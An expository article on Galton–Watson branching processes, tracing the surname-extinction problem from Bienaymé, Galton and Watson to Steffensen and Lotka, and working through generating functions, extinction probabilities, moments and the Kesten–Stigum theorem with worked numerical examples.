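# Galton–Watson branching processes: extinction, growth and the threshold at one offspring each

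## The question about family names and the process it led to

A Galton–Watson process is a model of a population in which every individual independently leaves a random number of offspring, with the same probabilities for all. It is the simplest branching process, a type of probability model for lines of descent. The probabilities of each possible number of offspring determine how likely a line is to die out and how fast it grows on average. Geneticists took up the model between the world wars to work out whether a new mutation would survive, and physicists used it after 1945 for the neutrons in a chain reaction, as the Swedish mathematician Peter Jagers recounts in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* (2009). Epidemiologists use it for the first rounds of infection in an outbreak, when a few cases may or may not become an epidemic.

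### Vanishing surnames

The model began with a puzzle about surnames. Nineteenth-century writers had noticed that prominent families, including noble houses, the descendants of famous men and the burgesses of old towns, kept disappearing. One popular explanation was that comfort and intellect lowered "fertility", a word that also covered failure to marry. The English polymath Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", thought this conclusion was hasty, but he took its consequences seriously. If it were true, the poor would supply most of each new generation, which he regarded as a degradation of the race.

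In 1873 the botanist Alphonse de Candolle argued that surnames can disappear by chance. Some couples have only daughters and some have no children, so a name that passes from father to son will sometimes die out. He added that a mathematician could calculate how quickly. In his preface to Watson and Galton, *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874), Galton wrote that nobody could tell whether the loss of a surname was a sign of lower fertility until somebody knew what proportion of families chance alone removes. He wanted that proportion as a baseline to compare with the historical records.

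Some years earlier, Galton had tried to compute an answer himself. He started with 10,000 imaginary people and some simple assumptions about average fertility, rounding to whole numbers at each step, but gave up after a few generations because the work became "intolerably tedious". He then asked some mathematicians privately, but none solved it. So in 1873 he sent the problem to the *Educational Times*, a periodical that printed mathematical problems for its readers to solve, and it was published as Problem 4001.

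In Galton's problem, the adult men of a large nation, each with a different surname, colonise a district. In every generation a fixed percentage of the men have no son who reaches adult life, another fixed percentage have one such son, and so on up to five. Galton asked what proportion of the surnames would be extinct after a given number of generations, and how many surnames would have a given number of bearers. Textbooks often simplify his question. In the lecture notes *Branching processes* (2019), Žitković says Galton asked how many sons the men must have on average for a name to last for ever. The theory eventually answered that question, but Galton posed a counting problem and did not mention a threshold.

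Galton complained that the first reader to reply had "wholly failed to perceive its intricacy". His friend Henry William Watson, a clergyman who had taught mathematics, then took on the problem at Galton's request, published some results in the same periodical and extended them for the joint paper of 1874. Watson's simplest case gives each man a one-third chance of no sons, one son or two sons, an average of exactly one. Out of a million surnames, Watson and Galton found 333,333 gone after one generation and 481,480 after two. By the fifth generation about 677,000 have gone (the paper gives 675,280 because of an arithmetical slip). The losses continue but slow down, from a third of a million in the first generation to about 45,000 in the fifth. Because each man has one son on average, the male population stays level while sharing fewer and fewer surnames. Watson and Galton described the two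 curves, a flat line for the people and a falling one for the names.

Watson went further and concluded that every surname must eventually disappear, even in a growing population, which is wrong.

### Bienaymé's note of 1845

Irénée-Jules Bienaymé, a French inspector general of finances with a passion for probability, had stated the right answer 29 years earlier. He spoke to the Société philomatique de Paris on 29 March 1845, and a summary appeared as *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*. He too had been reading about noble and bourgeois families dying out, and he wanted to show how a great many families could disappear within a few centuries while the population grew.

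He found that the survival of families depends on the average number of sons who replace each man. If the average is below one, the families die out. If it is exactly one, they still die out, but more slowly. If it is above one, the probability of extinction rises over time towards a limit below one, which is a root of a solvable equation.

He gave an example of the middle case, in which each man has an even chance of two sons or none. Of a hundred such families, about five would remain after 11 or 12 centuries, at three generations to the century. The English translation of the note has "5th generation" here, which cannot be right, because 11 or 12 centuries make about 35 generations, and about 22 of the hundred families would still remain at the fifth. Bacaër's *Bienaymé et l'extinction des familles (1845)*, a chapter of a French history of population mathematics, gives the 35th.

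The summary contains no proof. Bienaymé's friend Antoine-Augustin Cournot printed the details of the calculation in a book two years later, but almost nobody noticed either text. According to Bacaër, scholars found the note only in the 1970s and the passage in Cournot about twenty years later. In the encyclopedia entry *Bienaymé, Irenée-Jules*, the historian of probability Seneta calls the 1845 statement completely correct and dates the next correct one more than eighty years later. By then the English names were established, though some writers now say Bienaymé–Galton–Watson.

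### The definition

Zₙ is the number of individuals in generation n. The process starts with one founder, so Z₀ = 1. The offspring distribution is a list of probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂, …, where pₖ is the chance that an individual leaves exactly k offspring. These probabilities add up to one. In Galton's problem, they are his percentages divided by 100.

Each member of generation n draws a number of offspring from this distribution, independently of everyone else. The next generation is all of those offspring together:

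Zₙ₊₁ = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_k, where k = Zₙ

Here X₁ is the number of offspring of the first member of generation n, X₂ that of the second, and so on, with a new set of draws for every generation. Žitković compares this to every individual throwing its own many-sided die, whose faces 0, 1, 2, … come up with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂, …. The process is harder to follow than repeated throws of a single die because the number of dice in each round is itself random and depends on the results of the round before. If Zₙ = 0, the population is extinct, and every later generation is empty too because nobody is left to throw.

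Two numbers summarise the offspring distribution. The mean offspring number is the average of the distribution:

m = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

The offspring variance measures how widely individuals differ around that average:

σ² = (0 − m)² p₀ + (1 − m)² p₁ + (2 − m)² p₂ + …

Offspring distributions with the same mean m can have different variances σ². In Watson's example, a man is equally likely to have no sons, one or two, so m = 1 and σ² = 2/3. In Bienaymé's, he is equally likely to have two sons or none, so m is also 1, but σ² = 1. If every man had exactly one son, m would again be 1 and σ² would be 0.

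Bienaymé's two-or-none rule makes a good running example, because it is about as simple as a random offspring distribution can be. One can picture a cell that either divides in two or dies. Changing the odds gives three versions of it:

| Version | Chance of two offspring | Chance of none | m | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Critical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Supercritical | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

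For the supercritical version, the mean is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the variance is 1.2² × 0.4 + 0.8² × 0.6 = 0.96.

A family tree under this rule might look like this:

```
generation 0             founder              Z₀ = 1
                        /       \
generation 1           A         B            Z₁ = 2
                                / \
generation 2                   C   D          Z₂ = 2
                              / \
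generation 3                 E   F            Z₃ = 2

generation 4              (nobody)            Z₄ = 0
```

The founder, B and C each leave two offspring, while A, D, E and F leave none. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this exact tree is the product of the seven individual probabilities. In the supercritical version that is 0.6³ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0055.

Many different trees can produce the same generation sizes, which makes the probabilities laborious to calculate. Two generations can be done by hand. In the supercritical version, Z₂ is 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.496, because either the founder has no offspring or it has two and neither has any. Z₂ is 2 with probability 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.288, and 4 with probability 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.216. By the tenth generation there may be as many as 1,024 individuals, and there are far too many possible trees to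 list. Galton had run into the same difficulty with his 10,000 people.

### What the definition takes for granted

The definition is short because it leaves out a great deal, and four of the omissions matter.

The boldest assumption is independence: knowing how many children one individual has doesn't help predict how many another has, even a sibling. Real families share harvests, wars and diseases, and brothers share a household and an inheritance. Jagers sees independence as the core of the idea, since it turns the vague notion that individuals drive a population by their own actions into something one can calculate with. He calls it a proper idealisation but says it obviously takes us far from reality.

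The process also assumes the same offspring distribution for every individual in every generation. Watson and Galton concede that good statistics would probably show the chances shifting as a nation "progressed or retrograded", but they judge such changes too slow to upset the general conclusions. Bienaymé had reached nearly the opposite view, that the average must have moved, sometimes above one and sometimes below. He reckoned that historical time covers some 200 generations, so the average must have exceeded one or there would be nobody left. Yet he doubted that the earth was much more populous than it had once been. His belief about past populations was a guess, and a bad one over the long run, but his reasoning does not need it to be exact. A mean held at 1.2 for 200 generations would multiply a population by nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ on average, far more than the human population has grown.

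Watson's model assumes that generations do not overlap. It treats all of a man's sons as if they arrived at one birth, and all sons of one generation as if they lived and died together. Watson argued that the errors roughly cancel, because at any given date the model omits some descendants from later generations than average and counts others who have yet to be born. The assumption has very little effect on whether a line ever dies out, since a line ends once a whole generation has no sons. It matters more for how many years the growth or decline will take.

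Finally, the process has no limit on population size. An individual in a generation of a million has the same offspring distribution as a lone founder, so food shortages and crowding have no effect. This assumption is reasonable at first for a small population in a large territory, such as Galton's colonists, but becomes less so as the line grows.

### Three regimes

A Galton–Watson process is subcritical if its mean offspring number m is below one, critical if m equals one and supercritical if m is above one. These names fit the three versions of the running example and apply to any other offspring distribution with a finite mean.

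The central result concerns the extinction probability q, the chance that the line of one founder eventually dies out. If m ≤ 1, extinction is certain (q = 1). If m > 1, the line has a positive probability 1 − q of lasting forever. A supercritical line can still die out if p₀ > 0, but if it does, it usually does so early.

A family that is certain to die out can still last a long time. Bienaymé's families are critical, and five in a hundred of them survive for more than a thousand years.

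The one exception at m = 1 is the process in which every individual leaves exactly one offspring. Nothing in it is random, and the line goes on for ever with one member in each generation. Žitković works through the case in which each individual has one child or none, and shows that the extinction probability jumps from zero to one as soon as childlessness becomes possible. If one man in a million dies without a son and all the others have exactly one, the surname is certain to disappear, after a million generations on average.

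## Generating functions and the exact chance of extinction

Listing possible family trees becomes impractical after two or three generations. Watson instead encoded all the offspring probabilities in a single function and did the counting by algebra. This method gives the exact chance of extinction by any chosen generation and in the long run. According to Bacaër's *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics* (2011), it was well known in Watson's time and goes back to Abraham de Moivre.

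### One function for the whole distribution

The probability generating function of an offspring distribution is

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

where s runs from 0 to 1. For the supercritical version of the running example, f(s) = 0.4 + 0.6s². Each probability sits on its own power of s, which keeps them apart: the coefficient of s² is the chance of exactly two offspring.

The variable s can also be read as a probability. Suppose that each child is left-handed with probability s and right-handed otherwise, independently of the others. A parent with k children then has no right-handed children with probability sᵏ. Weighting sᵏ by pₖ and summing over k gives f(s), which is therefore the probability that a parent has no right-handed children. This includes parents with no children at all, since s⁰ = 1.

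Two values of f follow at once. If s = 0, nobody is left-handed, so a parent can pass only by having no children, and f(0) = p₀. If s = 1, everybody passes, and f(1) = 1. The slope of the curve holds the mean. Differentiating term by term gives

f′(s) = p₁ + 2p₂s + 3p₃s² + …

and at s = 1 this is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is the mean offspring number m. In the running example f′(s) = 1.2s, so f′(1) = 1.2. (When the number of offspring has no upper limit, f′(1) means the limit of the slope as s approaches 1 from below.)

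### Nesting the function to reach later generations

Suppose that each of the founder's grandchildren is left-handed with probability s. They are all left-handed exactly when every child of the founder has only left-handed children. Each child has only left-handed children with probability f(s), independently of its siblings, so the chance that this is true of all the founder's children is f(f(s)).

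In the running example this comes to

f(f(s)) = 0.4 + 0.6(0.4 + 0.6s²)² = 0.496 + 0.288s² + 0.216s⁴

The coefficients are the chances that generation 2 has zero, two or four members, and they match the earlier hand calculation. By the same reasoning, the generating function of Zₙ, the size of generation n, is fₙ, where fₙ means f applied n times.

One can build fₙ step by step by splitting the family at the founder, which gives fₙ(s) = f(fₙ₋₁(s)), or at the last generation, which gives fₙ(s) = fₙ₋₁(f(s)). Both give the same function, but the second takes more work. Watson and Galton split at the last generation, so they needed every coefficient of one polynomial before they could start on the next. Even with at most two sons per man, the polynomial for the fourth generation has powers up to s¹⁶.

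Splitting at the founder takes far less work if only extinction matters. The chance that generation n is empty is fₙ(0), the constant term, because setting s to zero wipes out everything else. Call it qₙ. Then

qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁), starting from q₀ = 0

and each generation costs one substitution of one number. In the running example q₁ = 0.4, q₂ = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.496, and so on:

| Generation | Chance that the line is extinct by then |
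|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 0.648 |

The probability that a line has died out by generation n, qₙ, rises quickly at first and then barely changes, because most lines that die out do so early. In Watson's example, where a man has zero, one or two sons with equal probability, qₙ = (1 + qₙ₋₁ + qₙ₋₁²)/3. This gives 0.632 for the fourth generation, whereas Watson's long expansion gave 0.641.

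### An equation for the extinction probability

The values in the table seem to approach a limit, which is the extinction probability q. We can find q without going through the generations.

Consider what has to happen to the founder's children. The founder's line dies out exactly when the line of every child dies out. Each child starts a fresh copy of the same process, so its line dies out with probability q, and the lines are independent. With k children, all the lines die out with probability qᵏ. Adding up over the possible numbers of children gives

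q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + … = f(q)

This is the left-handedness argument again, with "has a line that dies out" as the trait.

For the running example the equation is q = 0.4 + 0.6q². One solution is always available for nothing, because f(1) = 1 whatever the distribution, and lecture notes from the University of Auckland use this to factorise the equation quickly. Here it becomes

(q − 1)(0.6q − 0.4) = 0

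so q is either 1 or 2/3. The argument about the children does not settle which. It shows that q must solve the equation, and both numbers do. The solution 1 is there for a simple reason. Assume that every line is certain to die out. Then the lines of all the founder's children die out, hence so does the founder's, and the assumption has confirmed itself without any reference to how many children people have. A supposition can be consistent in this way and still be false.

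To decide between the two, we return to the sequence q₁, q₂, q₃, … A line that is extinct by generation n is also extinct by generation n + 1, so the sequence never decreases, and its terms, being probabilities, cannot exceed one. The sequence therefore has a limit, which is q. Since f is continuous, letting n tend to infinity on both sides of qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁) gives q = f(q) again. This derivation gives more information than the earlier one because it also identifies q as the limit of a sequence with a known starting point.

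Let r be any solution of r = f(r) between 0 and 1. The sequence starts at 0, which is no larger than r. The coefficients of f are all probabilities, so f never decreases as s grows, and q₁ = f(0) is therefore no larger than f(r) = r. Applying f repeatedly shows that every later term is also no larger than r, so the limit q is no larger than r either. Since q is itself a solution, it is the smallest one between 0 and 1. In the running example, the extinction probability q is 2/3, even though the mean number of offspring is 1.2.

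If individuals leave at most two offspring, the same factorisation always works. The general answer, set as an exercise in lecture notes from Durham University, is q = p₀/p₂ when p₂ is larger than p₀, and q = 1 otherwise. The probability p₁ drops out because an individual with one child only replaces itself, which delays the outcome without changing its probability. If the chances of no, one and two offspring are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, then q is 2/3 again, though the mean is now 1.15 instead of 1.2. The mean alone does not determine q, which also depends on the distribution of offspring numbers.

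For most distributions the equation has no such simple solution. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many independent opportunities, each unlikely to produce one. With mean λ its generating function is f(s) = e^(λ(s−1)), so q solves q = e^(−λ(1−q)), as Roch (2014) sets out in *Modern Discrete Probability*. For λ = 1.2, starting at zero and repeatedly substituting into the right-hand side gives q of about 0.686.

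Repeated substitution moves values away from the solution s = 1. If the running example starts at 0.99 instead of 0, the values fall, slowly at first, and reach 0.670 after 40 steps. Roch proves that in the supercritical case the sequence converges to q from any starting point below one. Suppose that 99 people in a hundred are left-handed. The chance that generation 40 contains no right-hander is then 0.670, only slightly more than the 0.667 chance that it contains nobody, because practically every line still alive by then has grown large enough to include a right-hander. The Durham notes state the general result that, unless everybody has exactly one child, a line either dies out or grows past every limit.

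### Why the slope at one decides

What remains is to show when the equation has a solution below one. The solutions are the points where the curve y = f(s) meets the diagonal y = s, so it helps to set the three versions of the running example against s itself:

| s | Subcritical, 0.6 + 0.4s² | Critical, 0.5 + 0.5s² | Supercritical, 0.4 + 0.6s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.616 | 0.520 | 0.424 |
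| 0.4 | 0.664 | 0.580 | 0.496 |
| 0.6 | 0.744 | 0.680 | 0.616 |
| 0.8 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 0.784 |
| 0.9 | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the subcritical and critical columns, f(s) stays above s until s = 1. In the supercritical column, f(s) starts above s but is below it at s = 0.8 and 0.9, so the curve must cross the diagonal between 0.6 and 0.8, and the exact crossing is at s = 2/3.

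The general argument depends on the shape of the curve. For now, we assume that p₀ is above zero and that some individuals leave two or more offspring. Then the slope p₁ + 2p₂s + 3p₃s² + … increases with s, so the curve bends upwards and is steepest at its right-hand end, where the slope is m.

If m is at most one, the slope of the curve is less than one everywhere to the left of s = 1. The curve and the diagonal meet at s = 1, and as s decreases from there the curve falls more slowly than the diagonal, so it stays above the diagonal for every s below one. The smallest solution is therefore 1, and extinction is certain.

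Suppose instead that m is above one. Just to the left of the corner, the curve is now below the diagonal, because it drops faster than the diagonal does. At s = 0 the curve is at p₀, which is above the diagonal. Because the curve is continuous, it must cross the diagonal in between, so there is a solution strictly between 0 and 1. There is only one, because a curve that bends upwards can meet a straight line at most twice, and one of those meetings is at the corner.

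When individuals leave either two offspring or none, the equation for the extinction probability has two solutions, 1 and the ratio of the chance of none to the chance of two. That ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the subcritical version, 1 in the critical version and 2/3 in the supercritical version. The second solution falls as two offspring become more likely, and it is a possible extinction probability distinct from 1 only when it is below 1. In a subcritical process it can be far above 1. In an Auckland example, each parent has two chances of a child, each succeeding with probability 1/4, so the mean is 1/2 and the solutions are 1 and 9.

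The result also holds in the cases set aside above. If p₀ = 0, everybody has at least one child, so zero solves the equation and q = 0. If nobody has more than one child and some have none, the curve is a straight line that meets the diagonal only at 1, so q = 1. If everybody has exactly one child, then f(s) = s, so every number from 0 to 1 is a solution and q is the smallest, 0.

### How Watson came to choose the wrong solution

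In Watson's second worked example, each man has five independent chances of a son, each with probability 1/4. The generating function is f(s) = ((3 + s)/4)⁵, and the probabilities of zero through five sons are roughly 0.237, 0.396, 0.264, 0.088, 0.014 and 0.001. The mean is 5/4. Watson thought real statistics might not look very different.

For binomial offspring distributions, Watson found the short recursion qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁) and remarked that with a table of logarithms one could compute a great many generations in a few minutes. Bacaër points out that Watson thought the recursion was peculiar to the binomial form, although it holds for every offspring distribution. Watson and Galton calculated that, of a thousand surnames, 237 would be extinct after one generation, 346 after two, 410 after three, 477 after five and 533 after ten.

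Watson then saw that the limit of these figures must satisfy y = f(y), noticed that y = 1 does, and stopped there. The actual limit is another solution, about 0.553, which can be checked by substitution: (3.553/4)⁵ ≈ 0.553. Of every thousand original names, only about 20 more die out after the tenth generation, and about 447 last for ever.

Watson's verbal argument probably did more harm than his algebra. He wrote that a lost surname can never come back and that "there is an additional chance of loss in every successive generation". Both statements are true, but they do not imply that every surname eventually dies out, because an endless series of additional chances can add up to less than one. In his own example, 27 names in a thousand are lost in the fifth generation and 6 in the tenth, and each later loss is a little over three quarters of the one before. Shrinking losses do not prove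 that some names survive, though, because the losses also shrink in Watson's other example, where the mean is exactly one and every name eventually disappears. The difference is how fast they shrink, which is not obvious from a table that stops at the tenth generation.

The growing population did not alert Watson to his mistake either. He knew that the mean was above one and that the number of men would increase without limit. He reconciled this with the loss of every surname by treating the original number of surnames as infinitely large, so that a vanishing fraction of them could still include an unlimited number of men. The explanation was ingenious but unnecessary, because a surname is not certain to die out when the mean is above one. Bacaër thinks that Watson was misled by de Candolle, who had suggested that all family names were bound to disappear. Jagers calls the passage "seductive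 verbiage" and finds it strange that Watson could have believed it, given that he had come second in his year in the Cambridge mathematics examinations.

### Who put it right

The mistake lasted for more than half a century. Galton reprinted the paper in an appendix to his 1889 book *Natural Inheritance*, and the statistician Karl Pearson summarised it in his biography of Galton in 1924 without noticing the error.

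Jagers describes one reader who had doubts, Pontus Fahlbeck, who wrote a two-volume study of the Swedish nobility, published in 1898 and 1902. Fahlbeck correctly explained, in words, how a whole population can grow while separate family lines keep dying out, and he concluded that no single family's extinction is inevitable. Watson's result contradicted this conclusion. Fahlbeck decided that both arguments were undoubtedly right, and consoled himself that the necessity in a calculation "has no power over reality". Watson's equation, solved correctly, supports Fahlbeck's conclusion.

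Three names usually come up in accounts of who corrected the error. The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher recast the problem in 1922 as the fate of a mutant gene in a large population. J. B. S. Haldane, also a geneticist, returned to it in 1927, and Jagers credits him with getting things "basically right". In 1929 the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, whose own family was dying out, posed the question about surnames again. He died childless that year, before the problem appeared in print. The Danish statistician Johan Frederik Steffensen answered it in 1930. Jagers calls his answer the really correct formulation, and Bacaër, in *Erlang and Steffensen on the extinction problem (1929–1933)*, calls it a complete solution.

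Accounts differ slightly on who deserves the credit. Bacaër says that the error was noticed in 1930, which favours Steffensen. Seneta says that more than eighty years separate Bienaymé's statement of 1845 from the next correct one, which leaves room for Haldane but rules out Fisher's paper of 1922. The fairest reading is that Haldane had the substance in 1927 and Steffensen supplied the full theorem three years later. Bienaymé and Cournot preceded both. Cournot described a gambler who starts with one écu and in every round spends all his money on lottery tickets at one écu each. Each ticket is an individual, its winnings are its offspring, and the chance of ruin is q.

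### American surnames in 1920

Alfred Lotka, who worked on population statistics for the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company in New York, read Steffensen's article and applied the theory to actual families. According to Hull (2001), in *A reconsideration of Lotka's extinction probability using a bisexual branching process*, writers on the subject generally regard Lotka's extinction probability as the first calculated for a specific population.

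Lotka took his data from the 1920 census of the white population of the United States. He noticed that the numbers of sons followed a simple pattern. Apart from the men with no sons, each further son was less common than the one before by a constant factor. In symbols,

p₀ = a, and pₖ = bcᵏ⁻¹ for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Bacaër gives the fitted values as a = 0.4825 and b = 0.2126. The probabilities must add up to one, which forces c = 1 − b/(1 − a), or about 0.589. The fitted distribution is then:

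| Sons | Share of men |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.026 |
| 6 or more | 0.037 |

Because the terms after p₀ form a geometric series, the generating function has a short form:

f(s) = a + bs/(1 − cs)

Setting this equal to s, multiplying out and using b = (1 − a)(1 − c) gives

cs² − (a + c)s + a = 0, or (s − 1)(cs − a) = 0

The solutions are 1 and a/c. With Lotka's numbers, a/c = 0.4825/0.5892 = 0.819. The mean number of sons is the slope at s = 1, which is (1 − a)²/b = 1.26, so the process is supercritical and the extinction probability is the smaller solution. The lecture slides *Noble names, branching processes, and fixation probabilities* give this probability as 0.82 and date Lotka's work to 1931.

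So a man in a growing population, in which couples had about two and a half children on average, had less than one chance in five of founding a male line that would last. Most of the risk falls in the first few generations. Putting Lotka's function through the recursion gives an extinction chance of 0.48 after one generation, 0.63 after two, 0.76 after five and 0.80 after ten, which leaves less than 0.02 for all later generations. Nearly half the men have no son, which accounts for more than half of the final figure.

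The algebra is exact, but the value 0.819 depends on the fitted curve and, through c, on how often men have large numbers of sons. It also assumes that men will always have sons in the proportions of 1920 and that brothers' families are independent of each other. We cannot tell from one census whether surnames vanished at this rate, and people also change their names. Hull questioned a different simplification, treating men as if they reproduced alone, and reworked Lotka's calculation with a two-sex branching process.

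## Expected population size and what the average hides

The men in Lotka's data had 1.26 sons each on average, so the expected number of male-line descendants grows by about a quarter each generation. Yet about 82% of lines die out. Both can be true because the average includes extinct lines, and a few large lines can offset many extinct ones.

### The mean and the variance

Suppose that generation n has k members. Each leaves m offspring on average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so generation n + 1 has km members on average. Averaging again over the possible values of k gives

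E[Zₙ₊₁] = m E[Zₙ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance could do. The process starts with one founder and each generation multiplies the average by m, so

E[Zₙ] = mⁿ

In the supercritical running example, where m = 1.2, the expected size is 1.44 in generation 2 and 6.19 in generation 10.

This proof does not require family sizes to be independent. The mean would still be mⁿ if brothers always had the same number of sons, as long as each man's expected number of sons is still m regardless of what happened in earlier generations.

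The variance does need independence, and it has two sources. If generation n has k members, their separate draws make the next generation vary around km with variance kσ², which is σ²mⁿ on average. But k is itself random, and every extra member adds m offspring on average, so the variance already present carries over, multiplied by m². Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, combine the two in a recursion:

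Var(Zₙ₊₁) = m² Var(Zₙ) + σ²mⁿ

Starting from Var(Z₀) = 0 and summing the geometric series gives

Var(Zₙ) = σ² mⁿ⁻¹ (mⁿ − 1)/(m − 1) if m ≠ 1

Var(Zₙ) = nσ² if m = 1

When m = 1, each generation adds σ² to the variance. For generation 2 of the running example, the probabilities already worked out for two and four members give an average squared size of 4 × 0.288 + 16 × 0.216 = 4.608, and subtracting 1.44² leaves a variance of 2.53. The formula gives the same value, 0.96 × 1.2 × 0.44/0.2 = 2.53.

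By generation 10 the variance is 128.6, so the standard deviation (its square root) is 11.3, nearly twice the mean. Since no generation can have fewer than zero members, a spread that wide means the distribution is very lopsided. It stays lopsided however long the process runs. In the running example, the ratio of standard deviation to mean keeps rising towards 2.

### Mean, median and surviving lines

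The table gives several summaries of the same process. The median is the size that splits the lines into a smaller half and a larger half.

| Generation | Mean size | Median size | Chance that the line is alive | Mean size of lines still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.600 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2 | 0.504 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.452 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.398 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0 | 0.352 | 17.6 |
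| 20 | 38.3 | 0 | 0.335 | 114 |

The last column is calculated from the second and fourth. Extinct lines add nothing to the mean, so dividing the mean (6.19) by the probability of survival (0.352) gives the average size of a surviving line, 17.6 members.

More than half of all lines are extinct by generation 3, so the median population is zero from then on, even though the mean grows without limit. In generation 10, about 65% of lines are extinct and another 7% have two, four or six members, so about 72% are below the mean of 6.2. Only the few lines with six members are close to that mean.

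If we pick one individual at random from all the members of generation 10 across a great many lines, its line has 27 members on average (the mean of Z₁₀² divided by the mean of Z₁₀), because large lines have more members to pick from. So the average line in generation 10 has 6, 18 or 27 members, depending on whether we sample founders, surviving lines or living individuals. Anyone who studies a population through its living members is sampling individuals and will see unusually successful lines.

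Majumdar and Rosso (2025), in *Extreme value statistics in a continuous time branching process*, found a similar split in the largest size a population has reached so far, when individuals divide or die at constant rates. Above the threshold, the distribution of this maximum has two parts, one that stops changing and a peak that moves exponentially toward larger sizes. The gap between them widens over time, and the mean falls in this gap, where there are hardly any populations.

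The mean still predicts the total population well when the process starts with many founders. Bovier and Kraut prove that the size of generation n divided by the number of founders tends to mⁿ as the number of founders grows. With 10,000 founders in the running example, generation 10 has about 61,900 members, give or take 1,100, but only about 3,500 of the founders have any descendants in that generation. The mean would therefore have been enough for a colonial governor planning food for Galton's settlers, but not for a settler who wanted to know whether his name would last.

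### A ratio that settles down

In the supercritical case, Wu (2015), in *Galton-Watson tree*, asks the natural next question: the mean grows like mⁿ, but does Zₙ itself? To answer it, we divide out the expected growth and look at the ratio

Wₙ = Zₙ/mⁿ

A line with 12 members in generation 10 of the running example has W₁₀ = 12/6.19 = 1.94, so it is nearly twice the mean size.

The average of Wₙ over all lines is one in every generation. A stronger statement holds for a single line. If generation n has k members, the next has km on average, and dividing by mⁿ⁺¹ gives k/mⁿ, the ratio the line already had. So whatever the ratio is now, its expected value one generation later is the same, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and a standard theorem says that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit. The limit of Wₙ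 is W. It differs from line to line, but for any one line it is eventually fixed, and if W is above zero then

Zₙ ≈ W mⁿ

for large n.

The ratio settles because large generations are predictable. If a generation has k members, the random error in the size of the next is of the order of √k, which is large compared with k when k is 4 and negligible when k is a million. Balister (2006), in *Branching Processes*, uses this reasoning as an informal argument for convergence. The step from Wₙ to Wₙ₊₁ adds σ²/mⁿ⁺² to the variance of the ratio, so each step adds less than the one before by a factor of m. Summing all the steps gives

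Var(W) = σ²/(m² − m)

which is 0.96/0.24 = 4 in the running example. *Branching Processes I*, a set of lecture notes, credits this result to the American mathematician Theodore Harris.

### The Kesten–Stigum theorem

The ratio Wₙ = Zₙ/mⁿ converges to a finite limit W, but W might be zero even for a line that survives and grows, if it grows more slowly than mⁿ. The constant average of Wₙ does not rule this out, because random quantities can have mean one at every step and still converge to zero. This happens in a critical process, where m = 1 makes Wₙ equal to Zₙ, which has mean one in every generation although every line dies out.

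Lyons, Pemantle and Peres (1995), in *Conceptual Proofs of L log L Criteria*, first show that W is either positive whenever the population survives or always zero. Each child of the founder starts a line with its own limit, and W is the sum of these limits divided by m. So W is zero exactly when every child's limit is zero. The probability that W = 0 therefore solves s = f(s), by the same reasoning that gave the equation for the extinction probability. The only solutions are q, which gives the first case, and 1, which gives the second.

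In 1966 Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found the condition that decides between them. Let X be the number of offspring of one individual, and suppose that m is finite and above one. Then these three statements are equivalent:

- P(W = 0) = q
- E[W] = 1
- E[X log X] is finite, counting X log X as zero when X = 0

The third statement limits how often very large families occur. It holds whenever family size has a maximum, as it does for Galton's colonists and any real human population. It also holds whenever the offspring variance is finite, because X log X is never larger than X². It can hold even when the variance is infinite, for instance when pₖ falls off like 1/k²·⁵. If the mean is finite, the statement fails only when the tail is very heavy, such as when pₖ is proportional to 1/(k log k)².

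The proof by Lyons and colleagues shows where the logarithm comes from. If we pool the members of generation n from many lines and pick one at random, a parent with k children is k times as likely to be among its ancestors as a parent with one child. The ancestors therefore have k children with probability kpₖ/m instead of pₖ. Each ancestor's other children start ordinary lines. If Y of them are born in generation j, their descendants contribute about Y/mʲ to the ratio Wₙ. The sum of these contributions stays finite unless Y keeps reaching mʲ, or equivalently log Y keeps reaching j log m, which happens only if log Y has an infinite average. Because the ancestors' families are weighted by size, that average is infinite exactly when E[X log X] is.

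If the condition fails, then as n increases, the ratio Wₙ grows without limit for the line of a random living individual but falls to zero for the line of a random founder. The mean of Wₙ stays at one because the lines with large values become larger as they become rarer.

In this case, surviving lines still grow almost as fast as mⁿ. Lyons and colleagues note that (log Zₙ)/n tends to log m for every surviving line, with or without the condition, so the lines fall behind mⁿ by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. For the heavy-tailed example above, that factor grows like a power of n. According to *Supercritical Superprocesses* (2017), Seneta proved in 1968 that dividing Zₙ by some other sequence of constants always gives a non-constant random limit. The lecture notes *Classical limit theorems* add that the constants can be chosen so that their successive ratios tend to m.

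### Early luck as a permanent head start

When the condition holds, W accounts for all of the long-run effect of chance on a line's size. In the running example, W averages 1 over all lines and is 0 for two lines in three, so it averages 3 over the surviving third. The variance of W over all lines is 4, so W² averages 4 + 1 = 5 over all lines and three times that, 15, among the survivors. The variance among survivors is therefore 15 − 3² = 6, and the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4.

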